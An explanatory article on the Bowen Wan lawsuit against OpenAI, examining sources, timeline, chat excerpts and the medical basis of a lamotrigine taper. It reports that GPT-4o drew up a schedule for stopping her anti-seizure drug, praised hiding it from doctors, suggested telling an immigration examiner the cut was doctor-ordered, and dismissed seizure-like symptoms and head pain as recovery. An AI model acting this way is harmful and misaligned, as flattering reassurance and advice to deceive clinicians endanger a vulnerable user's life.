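# The Bowen Wan lawsuit: ChatGPT, epilepsy medication and OpenAI's liability

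## The lawsuit, the drug and the chatbot in outline

The Bowen Wan lawsuit is a civil case in which two parents are suing OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, over the death of their only child. Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu, who live in China, filed it in San Francisco County Superior Court on October 27, 2026. Their daughter, a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon in Seattle, had epilepsy and died in February 2026. They allege that ChatGPT produced a plan for taking her off lamotrigine, the drug that controlled her seizures, that its replies encouraged her to hide the plan from her doctors, and that stopping the drug contributed to her death. *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026), published by the Swedish business site Realtid, lists the defendants as OpenAI, three related companies and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The parents bring eight claims, including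 negligence, product liability and wrongful death. They want compensatory and punitive damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT's safeguards on medical advice, according to *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (EconoTimes, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The suit's central charge is that ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine without a license, according to the summary line of Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Colliander reports that the case has joined the coordinated ChatGPT cases in San Francisco, where one judge hears the Californian suits against OpenAI. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law gives the number of that proceeding as JCCP 5431. JCCP stands for Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding, California's procedure for bringing similar lawsuits from different counties before the same judge.

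### Epilepsy, lamotrigine and SUDEP

A seizure is a burst of abnormal electrical activity in the brain. Depending on where it starts and how far it spreads, it may cause a few seconds of confusion and a gap in memory, or unconsciousness and convulsions. Epilepsy is a lasting tendency to have seizures without an immediate trigger such as a high fever. Even the person having a milder seizure can easily mistake it for tiredness or stress.

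Lamotrigine is a widely used anti-seizure drug. It works mainly by blocking sodium channels, the gates in nerve cells that open when a cell fires, which makes runaway firing less likely. It does not cure epilepsy, and it protects patients only while there is enough of it in the blood, so they take it every day and a doctor may order a blood test to check the level. Laboratories compare the result with a therapeutic range, the concentrations within which most patients benefit without serious side effects. Wan took 400 milligrams a day. On that dose she was down to a few seizures a month, Colliander writes, so her epilepsy was still active. The taper in this case, a stepwise reduction of the dose, went down to zero.

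SUDEP, or sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, is the death of a person with epilepsy that no injury, drowning, poisoning or other disease explains. A medical examiner reaches this finding by ruling out other causes, so it is more a category of death than an account of how the person died. Many of these deaths appear to follow a seizure that nobody witnessed. But people who take their medication faithfully also die this way, so a finding of SUDEP does not establish what brought on a particular death, and the parents' case depends on establishing that.

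### ChatGPT and GPT-4o

ChatGPT is an app whose replies come from an underlying model, which OpenAI changes over time. Wan used GPT-4o, a large language model, which is a program that learns statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and uses them to generate answers. OpenAI launched it on May 13, 2024, according to PPC Land's *parents sue openai after chatgpt drug advice killed their son*, an article about another family's suit. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* describes the model as notoriously sycophantic. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or reassure users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

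OpenAI relies on the difference between the app and the model in its public reply to the lawsuit. The difference also affects how to read Wan's chats. She began using ChatGPT more than a year before GPT-4o existed, so her earliest conversations were with older models. Her parents attribute the January 2026 plan specifically to GPT-4o.

### Timeline

Most of the dates come from the complaint that opened the parents' lawsuit or from the New York Times, whose reporters read Wan's chats. Other outlets have repeated them. *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026), from the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), retells the Times article. *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*, from India's Free Press Journal, draws on both the complaint and the Times article.

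| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 2009 | Wan, aged 14, receives a diagnosis of epilepsy | Colliander; year estimated from her age |
| February 2023 | Her chat record with ChatGPT begins | Times review, in 凤凰网 |
| May 2025 | She starts discussing changes of medication with ChatGPT | Complaint, in Free Press Journal |
| November 2025 | Amazon tells her that it will lay her off | Free Press Journal |
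| January 16, 2026 | Start of the plan to go from 400 milligrams a day to zero in about 25 days | Complaint, in EconoTimes |
| January 29, 2026 | She sees a doctor and declines a test of her lamotrigine level | Complaint, in EconoTimes |
| February 11, 2026 | She sends her last message, about pain in her head | Times review, in Free Press Journal |
| On or about February 12, 2026 | She dies | Complaint, in EconoTimes |
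| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | OpenAI, in EconoTimes |
| February 14, 2026 | Discovery of her body in her apartment | Complaint, in EconoTimes |
| October 27, 2026 | Her parents file the lawsuit | Lawyers' case page, in EconoTimes |

Much of the coverage treats the date of Wan's death as more certain than it is. Her parents write that she died "on or about" February 12, whereas WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026) states the 12th as fact. The often-repeated detail that GPT-4o disappeared from ChatGPT one day after she died therefore relies on an estimated date. OpenAI had already announced the model's retirement, Free Press Journal notes, so the removal was not a response to her death.

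### What each source can establish

A complaint sets out what the plaintiffs say happened and which legal claims they think follow from it. It is not evidence, and nobody has yet testified about its contents before a jury. However, California lawyers who sign a complaint vouch that its factual allegations have support or are likely to have it after further investigation, though they also choose which messages to quote. If OpenAI asks the judge to dismiss the case at the start, the judge will assume the alleged facts are true, so a win for the parents at that stage would not prove any of them.

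The complaint is a public court record, and the family's lawyers, the Schenk Law Firm, keep a page about the case online. Most readers will learn about it from news reports, though, and their wording can change the impression. *Seattle woman's family sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT coached her off medication* (2026), from the Seattle station KIRO 7, describes a "rapid taper" over roughly 25 days. WPXI, a Pittsburgh station working partly from KIRO 7's report, says she came off the drug "slowly" over the same 25 days. Whether that pace is fast or slow for lamotrigine is a medical question that neither report's wording settles.

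The chat record is not public. Outsiders know it through excerpts in the complaint and Teddy Rosenbluth's New York Times article of October 27, 2026, which the Singapore paper The Straits Times republished as *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). The New York Times obtained the full record from February 2023 until Wan's death, according to 凤凰网, and it runs to more than 270,000 messages from both sides. Wan sent an average of more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. If each got one reply, that year accounts for around 156,000 of the total.

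A review of the whole record can show what Wan and the chatbot wrote, in what order and how often. The Times counted at least 158 occasions on which she raised concerns about the taper. It also found, as WPXI relays, that the chatbot occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, though most of the time it did not. Plaintiffs have little reason to dwell on those replies, so the article is a useful check on the complaint. It is not fully independent, because both draw on the same conversations, and without the record no outside reader can verify the count of 158 or see the context of a quoted line.

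Even the full set of messages would not show directly which tablets Wan took on a given day, or whether an episode she described was a seizure. There is some physical evidence about the tablets. Her parents report in the complaint that a test after her death found 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per milliliter of blood, about a fifth of the bottom of the laboratory's range of 3 to 14. That fits with her having cut the drug drastically, as the messages suggest.

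The medical examiner of King County, which includes Seattle, officially determined that Wan died of SUDEP. Of all the material, this finding is the most independent of the dispute between the parents and OpenAI, because the examiner classifies deaths regardless of who may later sue. The public knows of it through the complaint, the family's law firm and the press rather than from the examiner's own report. As reported, it covers only the cause of death. The parents allege that the taper and ChatGPT caused the death, but the reported finding does not include either claim.

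The two sides' statements mainly show how each wants the public to understand the case. Benjamin Schenk, the family's lawyer, says in a press release that ChatGPT diagnosed Wan, wrote her a dose-by-dose schedule and adjusted it when she had seizures, and that this is practicing medicine. Colliander, who quotes him, more cautiously says that Wan wrote of confusion, gaps in time and episodes that resembled her earlier seizures. Schenk may well be right, but he presents the symptoms she described as a diagnosis of seizures.

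In a short comment to the Times, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available, EconoTimes reports. The company added that newer models are better at recognizing when a situation needs urgent attention. In the parts of the comment that news outlets have published, OpenAI neither disputes the messages nor accepts that they played a role in her death.

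The many articles about the case can make all this look better confirmed than it is, because most rely on the complaint, the Times or both. Details also shift as outlets shorten one another's stories. Free Press Journal, for instance, places the chatbot's phrase "self-initiated dosage adjustment" in a passage about how Wan hid her plans for lamotrigine, the drug that controlled her seizures. 凤凰网's *ChatGPT被指教唆癫痫患者减药致其去世，OpenAI遭起诉* (2026), a longer retelling of the Times article, ties the phrase to an earlier episode involving a different medicine. Before the taper began, Wan had asked her epilepsy specialist, Nicholas Poolos, to replace a newly prescribed antidepressant, and the phrase referred to secretly cutting the replacement tablets into quarters.

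Some of the most useful evidence may be in OpenAI's records. It remains unclear whether Wan's repeated worries set off any alert in the company's safety systems, according to 凤凰网's *31岁华人女工程师之死，和ChatGPT的“致命”建议* (2026). The parents' lawyers can request such records in discovery, when each side in a lawsuit can require the other to hand over relevant documents.

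## Wan's illness, job loss and reliance on ChatGPT

In January 2026, when Wan asked ChatGPT about taking less lamotrigine, she had lived with epilepsy for about 17 years and had been off work since 2021. Her medical records are not public, so much of the published account of those years comes from what she told a chatbot or what her parents and neurologist later told the Times.

### Her illness and her leave from Amazon

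Medication controlled Wan's seizures for years after she was diagnosed at 14, but the drug eventually stopped working. According to 凤凰网's retelling of the Times article, she tried others and still sometimes had several seizures in a day. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026), an article for the technology site Futurism, describes her seizures from around 2021 as near-daily.

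Wan worked on machine learning at Amazon, according to Colliander. She went on disability leave in 2021 and spent most of her time at home, afraid of having a seizure in public. She found it hard to make new friends, and frequent calls with her parents in China became one of her main links to other people. Her doctors discussed whether she was a candidate for brain surgery. Epilepsy surgery removes or disconnects the area where seizures start. Neurologists usually consider it only after at least two suitable drugs have failed, so the discussion suggests that her medication was working poorly.

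A new drug, lamotrigine, reduced her seizures from almost daily to a few a month, a drop of roughly 90%, as her doctors gradually raised the dose over about a year before November 2025. People who have seizures that often usually still can't drive, but she could realistically think about going back to work for the first time in about four years.

The improvement was therefore recent when she began to consider stopping the drug that had caused it. She knew well what life with uncontrolled seizures was like, which may be partly why she kept raising worries about the taper after it began.

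### ChatGPT as adviser and companion

Wan started using ChatGPT in 2023, at first for advice on relationships, health insurance and disability benefits. These are ordinary uses, and insurance and benefits involve a lot of paperwork for someone on long-term leave in a foreign country. She wrote in Chinese, so every English quotation from her chats is a translation.

Wan sent ChatGPT an average of more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. That is over 200 a day, or about one every four or five minutes over 16 waking hours. She wrote in long sessions, some of which lasted for hours and ran late into the night. The message count is a better measure of how much of her day the app took up than of how far she trusted it, because a person can send many short messages about trivial things.

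In March 2025, Wan wrote to ChatGPT that she sometimes started to think of it as a friend, whatever they were talking about, according to a 凤凰网 article. This was about two months before the first exchange about medication that the complaint describes.

Over the same period, she called her parents less. Her father, Qun Wan, said that she didn't talk with them as much once she had ChatGPT. Both parents say she used to tell them almost everything and used to be skeptical when ChatGPT got something wrong. After her death, they found the conversations on her phone. They say they hardly recognized their daughter, and her mother, Meiqin Xu, compared it to a spell.

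The parents are plaintiffs, and they are describing these changes after reading the chats and losing their only child, but their account may still be accurate. Phone records could show whether and when the calls became less frequent, but not why. Wan's isolation began with her seizures, about two years before she started using ChatGPT, so the chatbot did not create it. The parents make the narrower claim that ChatGPT took over part of the role they had played, which the friend message and the hours of late-night chat make plausible.

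### The antidepressant episode of 2025

The complaint alleges that Wan's lamotrigine taper followed a pattern that began in May 2025, when she had a new prescription for an antidepressant. She was still on leave and worried that the drug would dull her thinking and hinder her return to software work, so she asked ChatGPT whether it would affect her ability to write code. She had the chatbot compare drugs and doses, then help her write to Nicholas Poolos, her neurologist and one of the heads of UW Medicine's regional epilepsy center in Seattle. In the message, she asked for a different drug at a very low starting dose.

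Poolos agreed to change the drug. But he questioned the dose, which he thought was too low to have any effect.

Wan pasted his answer into ChatGPT, which advised her to let him prescribe as he saw fit and then decide for herself how low to start. In the Chinese wording given by 凤凰网, she should accept the 5-milligram tablets while knowing privately that she was getting them in order to take less. Dupré reports that ChatGPT also suggested she could "start microdosing".

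Wan then asked whether they could "cut the pills ourselves after getting the medication, but without telling the doctor". (The plural in "ourselves" may be hers or the translator's.) ChatGPT's answer began "yes, you can absolutely do that". It called this a common form of "self-initiated dosage adjustment" and said that some doctors tacitly permit it, especially for patients as "highly cognitively sensitive" as she was. Several medical professionals told the Times that they had never heard the term and would not advise a patient to do this.

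Shorter versions of the story leave out the order of the messages. In one of 凤凰网's two articles, the chatbot tells Wan to quarter the tablets in private, as though the whole idea came from the software. In the longer retelling, the plan came from both sides, and each message went a little further than the last. ChatGPT first proposed that she depart from the prescribed dose, and Wan then raised the question of not telling Poolos. ChatGPT enthusiastically approved and gave a reason why this was normal, whereas a pharmacist or nurse would probably have objected.

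Doctors often ask patients to cut tablets, particularly when starting a drug gently. The danger here was that Poolos would not know. If Wan took a quarter of a 5-milligram tablet, or 1.25 milligrams, while Poolos believed she was taking all 5, he would be judging the wrong dose at her next appointment. If her mood had not improved, he could reasonably have concluded that 5 milligrams was too little or that the drug did not suit her, and raised the dose or switched her to another drug. He would also have struggled to interpret any side effect.

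Doctors call a patient's deliberate departure from a prescription "intentional non-adherence". It is common, and they generally treat it as a problem to discuss openly. The phrase in ChatGPT's reply presented this behavior as an accepted method. The Times asked only a handful of clinicians, so their reaction does not prove that no doctor has ever used the phrase, but it is strong evidence against the claim that the practice was common and accepted under that name.

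Neither of 凤凰网's articles reports whether Wan cut the tablets. The episode is therefore good evidence of the advice she received and her willingness to hide a dose from her doctor, but weaker evidence of the dose she took.

Wan's father has acknowledged that she had previously changed her medication on her own. This complicates the family's case because it suggests that she did not need a chatbot to give her the idea of managing her own treatment. How much this helps OpenAI depends on details such as when she made the changes, how large they were and whether she had discussed them with ChatGPT. Occasionally adjusting a dose is also different from following a written schedule to stop taking a drug completely.

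### The layoff and the February deadline

In November 2025, on her 31st birthday, Wan learned while still on medical leave that she was among the employees Amazon was going to lay off. Her job and her US work authorization would both end in mid-February 2026, 凤凰网 reports, and she was waiting for the company's lawyers to provide material for her green card application. She had about three months to find a new employer after about four years away from work.

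Law360 describes Wan only as a "Chinese national", and none of Colliander, Dupré and 凤凰网 gives her visa category, so it is hard to say exactly what she faced. On the usual employer-sponsored visas, a foreigner may work only for the sponsoring company, so permission to work ends with the job. Permission to stay can last longer. Under section 214.1(l)(2) of Title 8 of the Code of Federal Regulations, people on eight kinds of work visa can keep their status for up to 60 consecutive days after their job ends, or until their authorized stay runs out if that comes sooner. These visas include the H-1B, the usual one for foreign software engineers. Holders generally cannot work during this time, but they can look for a new employer to sponsor them, apply to change to another status or prepare to leave.

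If Wan held one of these visas and her employment ended in mid-February, the 60 days could have let her stay until mid-April. The longer 凤凰网 account, in which she had to find work by mid-February to stay, would then put the deadline about two months too early, unless her authorized stay expired when her job ended. The difference may not matter much for understanding her state of mind, which would have depended on the deadline she believed she had.

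The green card added to the pressure. An employer sponsoring one normally has to show the government that it could not find a suitable American worker before it petitions on the employee's behalf. The employee files the final application. Someone who loses the job early in this process usually needs a new employer to start it again, but someone whose final application has been pending for at least 180 days can often transfer it to a similar job. It is unclear which stage Wan had reached, but she was still waiting for material from Amazon's lawyers, which suggests that at least some of the work remained.

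Three days into the taper, according to the complaint, Wan asked ChatGPT whether a record showing 150 milligrams of medication would look better than one showing 200 at her green card medical examination. ChatGPT said it would, because an immigration officer would be less likely to ask for more documents. The examination mainly checks for certain communicable diseases, missing vaccinations, drug abuse or addiction, and disorders that come with dangerous behavior. Treated epilepsy is not in itself grounds for refusal under these criteria, and none of them depends on whether a patient takes 150 or 200 milligrams of a prescribed drug. Wan's fear was understandable but had little basis in the rules, and ChatGPT's answer made it seem reasonable.

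Her main worry was the interviews. She expected technical tests and conversations in English, and she believed that lamotrigine was affecting her thinking and slowing her speech. She may have been right, but she was also still having seizures, had been out of practice for four years and was preparing under great stress for interviews in a language other than the one she used with ChatGPT. Any of these can make a person slow to find words, so her messages cannot show how much of her difficulty, if any, came from the drug.

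### Motive, reliance and cause

Wan wanted to think and speak clearly enough to work. This motive was her own, and it is one of the better-documented parts of the case. The same concern had led her to question the antidepressant in May 2025, six months before the layoff notice gave her a deadline. OpenAI's lawyers could fairly point out that in both episodes she came to ChatGPT with a goal already in mind.

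The record supports the parents better on Wan's plan than on her goal. When Poolos, a specialist who knew her history, told her that the dose was too low, she took his message to ChatGPT to find out what to do about it. This is the clearest sign of her reliance on the chatbot. At least for the rest of that exchange, she was using it to decide whether to follow her doctor's advice, not just to gather information to discuss with him. GPT-4o was a poor choice for this because of its well-known tendency to agree with users.

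None of this establishes what caused her death. Whether ChatGPT made the difference depends on what Wan would have done without it, and her history supports more than one answer. She had changed her medication on her own before and was under enormous pressure, so she might have cut the lamotrigine anyway, perhaps with instructions from an internet forum. Without a schedule and steady reassurance, she might also have abandoned the attempt on the first bad day. Or she might have taken the problem to Poolos, who had agreed to change a different prescription at her request eight months earlier.

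## What the chat record shows about the taper and its concealment

In January 2026, Wan asked ChatGPT whether she could take less lamotrigine to speak better in job interviews. The resulting plan went further, cutting her dose from 400 milligrams a day to zero within weeks. No doctor had recommended it, according to KIRO 7's summary of the complaint.

### How the question became a schedule

GPT-4o's early replies included advice to consult a doctor. Over several hours, the chatbot gradually replaced that advice with praise for adjusting the medication herself, according to 凤凰网's account of the Times review. As she kept asking, it produced new timetables and predicted how her speech would improve.

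The warnings may have stopped partly because a chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. After it has approved of a plan a few times, it becomes more likely to approve again and less likely to give a new warning. But Wan was also pushing. When she had one timetable she asked for another, and she may simply have kept going until the warnings stopped. The two explanations are hard to separate because each of her messages was also a response to what she had just read.

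News outlets differ on who made the schedule. Law360 writes that, in the parents' account, ChatGPT "designed" it, whereas KIRO 7 describes a schedule "created with the chatbot". KIRO 7's wording accounts for Wan's repeated requests but doesn't make clear that she wanted to cut the dose and ChatGPT supplied the doses and dates.

It is less clear who first proposed stopping the drug entirely. In 凤凰网's retelling, Wan asks about reducing the dose and the chatbot responds with a plan to stop. If that is the true order, the chatbot introduced the idea of stopping, which would be much worse for OpenAI than if it had filled in the details of a decision she had already made. But a summary this short could easily have left out a message in which she asked to stop completely.

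The timing seems to have come from her calendar. Twenty-five days from January 16 ends on about February 9, just before her job and work authorization were due to end. WPXI reports that the complaint also alleges the reductions later sped up, in which case she would have reached zero sooner. The family's lawyer, Benjamin Schenk, says ChatGPT adjusted the schedule when she had seizures. The only change of pace in the published accounts is an acceleration, so this adjustment may not have been the slowdown a cautious doctor would make.

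When Wan wrote that she did not trust doctors, the chatbot replied that their advice came from avoiding risk rather than from considering what was best for her. But continuing a working anti-seizure drug mainly reduces the patient's own risk of seizures, so caution was in Wan's interest, even though doctors do sometimes order a test or continue a prescription because they fear blame. Her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, later told the Times that he would not have considered taking her off lamotrigine, but the chatbot had given her a reason to dismiss that answer before she had asked him.

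### What to tell the examiner and the doctor

Three days into the taper, she and ChatGPT discussed whether a record of 150 or 200 milligrams would look better at her green card medical examination. ChatGPT favored the lower figure. 凤凰网 reports that ChatGPT eventually reset the lowest dose in the plan to 150 milligrams and advised her to say at the examination that she was reducing her medication on a doctor's orders.

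She had no such orders, so this was advice to lie to a doctor whom the US government authorizes to examine immigrants. An applicant who willfully misrepresents a material fact can become ineligible for a green card. Her dose was probably not material, given what the examination checks for, but telling the truth would have avoided that risk. The examination may never have taken place, because her application was still incomplete.

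The 150-milligram figure also conflicts with the reports of a taper to zero, including the one earlier in the same 凤凰网 article. Most likely it was the lowest dose in one version of the plan, written with the examination in mind, and a later version removed it. An exchange near the end supports this: Wan asked about going back on the drug, and ChatGPT's answer was to stay at zero the next day. The full messages would settle the question, but they are not public.

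On January 29, about halfway through the planned 25-day taper, Wan saw a primary care doctor. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT had told her not to mention the taper. The doctor wanted a blood test to measure her lamotrigine level, but Wan declined. According to the complaint, ChatGPT praised her for declining and acknowledged that the test might have revealed unstable levels of the drug.

That acknowledgment is among the most damaging details for OpenAI. A doctor would need to know about an unstable level, but the chatbot's reply treated it as a good reason to have avoided the test. This reply fits the parents' claim that ChatGPT portrayed doctors as obstacles to get around.

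According to 凤凰网's account of the Times review, the chatbot spoke approvingly of Wan's hiding the plan from her primary care doctor, which is a slightly weaker claim than that it advised her to hide it. Both could be true, with the advice coming before the appointment and the approval afterwards. The wording of her question would matter a great deal, because "How do I keep this from the doctor?" would show that she had already decided to hide the plan, while "What should I tell the doctor?" would invite the chatbot to recommend openness. In the earlier episode with the antidepressant tablets, Wan herself brought up not telling Poolos, so the idea of concealment did not always start with the chatbot.

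The declined test might not have alerted doctors to the problem. The amount of lamotrigine in the blood falls roughly in line with the dose, so halfway through the taper her result could still have been within the therapeutic range. It might have looked normal to a doctor who had no earlier result to compare it with. A doctor who knew about the taper would have interpreted the same result very differently, so her silence about the plan may have mattered more than the missing test.

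### How ChatGPT explained the warning signs

Within days of starting the taper, Wan was describing confusion, lost time and a feeling of being in another world, according to 凤凰网. Several of these experiences resembled her past seizures. The Times review and the complaint together give this picture of what she reported and how the chatbot explained it:

| What Wan described | ChatGPT's explanation | Basis |
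|---|---|---|
| Trouble understanding what she read | Her brain was moving from control by the drug to regulating itself | Times review |
| Sitting on the sofa with her computer, then lying in bed with no idea what had happened in between | A "low-power mode" before sleep | Times review |
| Another abnormal sensation | Now that she was coming off the drug, she was beginning to think about time, death and identity | Times review |
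| Pain in her head | A harmless and necessary part of recovery | Complaint |

A seizure was the first possibility to consider for the sofa episode, because Wan had epilepsy, had recently cut her medication and had experienced similar gaps during earlier seizures. The explanation in the chat would be a passable guess for most people, who do sometimes doze off at a computer and stumble to bed without remembering it. The phrase "low-power mode" sounds technical but is not a diagnosis a neurologist would recognize. As a software engineer, Wan may have found the comparison between her brain and a laptop unusually easy to accept.

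More seriously, the explanations present bad signs as good ones. On this reasoning, the taper was helping if Wan read more easily, and her brain was learning to regulate itself if she read less easily, so no symptom could count against the plan. A doctor supervising a taper would tell the patient at the outset which symptoms mean she should stop the taper and call.

After one of the episodes, Wan wrote that she was "a little scared". ChatGPT answered that she had absolutely no need to worry. Colliander also quotes this answer, in Swedish, and it has always been published without the messages around it. Schenk, quoted by WPXI, argues that the model used what people told it to present itself as "a comforting and knowledgeable and warm guide". The reply sounds comforting. Whether it was knowledgeable depends on what her symptoms meant medically, but no one could have known from a text message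 that there was nothing to worry about.

### The question about resuming the drug

Near the end, Wan herself asked whether she should restart lamotrigine and taper off it more slowly, which was safer than the course she was on. According to 凤凰网, ChatGPT told her to keep her dose at zero the next day and encouraged her to keep going even if she felt unwell, spoke slowly and slept badly.

She had wanted to cut the drug because of her slow speech, so when her speech became slower, the taper was failing by her own standard. The chatbot had predicted that her language would improve, but it now told her to continue despite the slower speech.

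The answer also doesn't fit well with the simplest account of what went wrong, that GPT-4o just agreed with whatever Wan wanted. A model that always agreed with her would have agreed that she should resume the drug. GPT-4o held to the plan instead, possibly because weeks of earlier messages had treated the plan as sound and discomfort as progress. Or she may have asked for reassurance, with something like "should I go back on it, or am I just being impatient?", and the chatbot supplied it. The published summaries give the substance of her question but not its wording, so they can't rule this out.

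The Chinese report describes ChatGPT's answer with the verb 要求, which can mean "ask" or "require", so it is unclear whether ChatGPT firmly instructed her to take nothing the next day or suggested that she could wait. A firm instruction would be worse, but either answer would have discouraged her from taking the drug.

### The last message

On the evening of February 11, Wan asked whether the pain in her head was like the pain of a fever. ChatGPT replied that the pain was not dangerous and was a necessary part of recovery. "This is your brain working to rebuild itself," it wrote (translated from 凤凰网's Chinese wording). It also offered to make a chart comparing pain from stopping the drug with pain from a fever.

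The complaint puts her message at 8:01 p.m. Pacific time and the reply one second later. The speed means little, because GPT-4o normally begins answering almost at once, whatever the question. It is more telling that the reply, as reported, gave a conclusion without first asking any questions, then offered a chart. A nurse on a telephone helpline would have asked when the pain began, how bad it was and whether she had fallen or blacked out.

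凤凰网's other article places the last message after 11 p.m. This is almost certainly the same message in a different time zone, since 8:01 p.m. in Seattle is 11:01 p.m. in New York, where the Times is based. The conversation file that ChatGPT users can download stores times as a count of seconds, so the hour a reader sees depends on the time zone used to convert it. In China, where her parents were, the message was sent just after noon on February 12.

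She wrote nothing after this message, though in 2025 she had averaged more than 200 messages a day. She may have gone to sleep, so the last message doesn't establish the hour of her death, but the sudden stop makes a death that night or early on February 12 more likely than one much later. This supports the "on or about" date in the complaint. Her parents asked an acquaintance to check on her, and the acquaintance found her body three days after the message.

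### The 158 worries and the advice to see a doctor

The Times counted at least 158 expressions of worry. If they all fell between January 16 and February 11, she averaged about six a day. If she was also writing as often as she had in 2025, roughly one message in 37 contained such a worry. She was evidently uneasy throughout, but someone who read only a short stretch of the chats might have missed how often she expressed worry.

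The count can help either side. The parents can argue that the chatbot had at least 158 opportunities to tell her to stop and call her doctor. OpenAI could answer that a person who raises a danger this many times knows about it, and that Wan chose to go on. She did know the danger, having lived through years of frequent seizures. But she was asking whether these particular symptoms were dangerous, and the chatbot kept telling her that they were not. If it convinced her that she had not just had a seizure, knowing that the drug prevented seizures would not have helped her much.

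The total also doesn't show how many of the 158 worries were met with advice to get medical help, which both sides will want to know. The chatbot gave such advice only occasionally, and 凤凰网 writes that it was missing from many of the conversations about dangerous symptoms. A general suggestion to consult a professional is much more useful after an unexplained gap in awareness than during a discussion of interview technique.

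Even so, these replies weaken any claim that ChatGPT consistently kept her away from medical care. It gave Wan the right advice in this very conversation, and she did not act on it. She distrusted doctors, wanted the taper to work, and had hidden a dose from a doctor before, or at least planned to. She might have ignored a much firmer warning too. But she rarely got a firm one, which is a problem for OpenAI. Along with advice to trust her doctors, she got replies that questioned their motives and praised her for keeping things from them.

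### Gaps in the record

Even the complete record the Times obtained may have gaps. ChatGPT users can delete conversations, and the app offers a temporary mode that leaves nothing in the user's history. The record would not include any chats Wan deleted or held in that mode, or anything Wan looked up in a search engine or an online forum. OpenAI's logs may fill some of these gaps.

The public has only a few dozen lines of the chats, quoted or paraphrased. The answer about staying at zero is alarming in almost any context, so the missing text matters less there. The shift from "ask your doctor" to praise is a judgment about hours of conversation, and readers have to trust the reporters on it.

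Wan's chats were in Chinese, and the English coverage quotes them in translation. 凤凰网's articles translate that coverage back into Chinese, so their quotations may differ from what she or the chatbot wrote. Exact wording is therefore unreliable, especially in 凤凰网's articles. Arguments that depend on the tone of a single phrase, such as whether "no need to worry" was casual comfort or a medical assurance, should wait for the original text. In court, each side would probably bring its own translator.

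The largest gap in the chat record is which doses Wan actually took. She could have skipped doses, reduced them faster than planned or gone back on the drug for a night without mentioning it, and one blood reading after her death cannot show what she took over four weeks. Her pharmacy records and a count of the tablets left in her apartment would narrow the possibilities. The blood test she declined on January 29 would also have helped, because it would have provided a measurement from the middle of the taper.

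## What medicine says about stopping lamotrigine and the cause of death

There is no blood test from the middle of the taper, so any explanation of Wan's death has to rely on the autopsy finding, one drug level measured afterwards and research on other people with epilepsy. The research gives strong reasons to think her plan was dangerous. It is harder to show that the plan killed her, because people with epilepsy like hers sometimes die suddenly even when they take all their medication.

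### How lamotrigine prevents seizures

Lamotrigine blocks sodium channels, which let electrically charged sodium into a nerve cell when it fires. Each channel stays open for about a thousandth of a second, then locks shut and cannot open again until it resets. Lamotrigine binds mostly to locked channels and slows their resetting. This has little effect on a cell that fires occasionally, because its channels have time to recover. During a seizure, cells fire in rapid bursts, so many more of their channels are locked at any moment and the drug has a much stronger effect. It can therefore suppress seizures while leaving most ordinary brain activity alone. It also reduces the release of glutamate, the main chemical that nerve cells use to excite one another.

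For Wan, the likeliest result of stopping was therefore a return towards the near-daily seizures she had before she took it.

Withdrawal can also make seizures temporarily worse than they would have been without treatment. Nerve cells adapt to a drug over months or years, and when it disappears quickly they may be more excitable than before. The evidence for this rebound is much better for sedating anti-seizure drugs, such as phenobarbital and the benzodiazepines, than for lamotrigine. Even without a rebound, doctors would worry about withdrawal in a patient like Wan, whose epilepsy was still active on the full dose.

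### The pace of the taper

The FDA-approved prescribing information for Lamictal, the original brand of lamotrigine, recommends tapering the drug over at least two weeks, cutting the dose by about half each week. GSK, which makes Lamictal, publishes the same minimum. PrescriberPoint's *Lamotrigine Prescribing Information*, which covers extended-release tablets, allows a faster withdrawal when safety concerns require it. A dangerous skin rash, the subject of the drug's most prominent warning, would be one such concern.

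The label also has separate warnings about withdrawal seizures and SUDEP, as the contents list from the generic manufacturer Taro (2023) shows. The SUDEP warning reports 20 sudden unexplained deaths among 4,700 patients with epilepsy in studies before the drug's approval, or about 3.5 per 1,000 patients a year. That rate is within the range for similar patients who were not taking lamotrigine, so it mostly reflects how dangerous the patients' epilepsy was rather than an effect of the drug.

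At the label's fastest pace, a patient on 400 milligrams a day would take 200 for a week and 100 for another week, then stop. Wan's plan ran for about 25 days, 11 days longer. The "rapid taper" in some news reports was not rapid by the label's standard, and OpenAI's lawyers may well point this out. However, neurologists often take months to withdraw a drug from someone who has been free of seizures for years.

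The total length of a taper also doesn't show how large each cut was. A 25-day plan can still include one cut that is far too large, and the complaint reportedly alleges that Wan's reductions sped up. Her taper would have been shorter than the two-week minimum only if she reached zero before January 30, the day after she saw her primary care doctor. The published accounts don't give enough of the intermediate doses to show whether she did.

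### Stopping a drug that was working

Even a gradual taper would have left Wan with active epilepsy and no lamotrigine. The two-week minimum is guidance for doctors on how to withdraw the drug and doesn't address whether a patient should stop taking it. PrescriberPoint's text shows this by opening with the condition "If a decision is made to discontinue therapy".

Neurologists usually consider ending treatment when a patient has had no seizures for at least two years, and some patients relapse even then. They also withdraw a drug when it fails or causes serious harm, normally while introducing another. Wan was still having seizures, the drug was clearly helping, and the plan, as reported, did not include a replacement. Spreading the reductions over six months would have lowered the risk from a sudden drop in dose, but her epilepsy would still have been left untreated.

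The advantage of a slower taper is that seizures may return while the patient is still on a partial dose, which gives a doctor time to stop the reduction and restore the previous dose. But someone has to recognize the seizures, and ChatGPT attributed Wan's seizure-like episodes to harmless causes.

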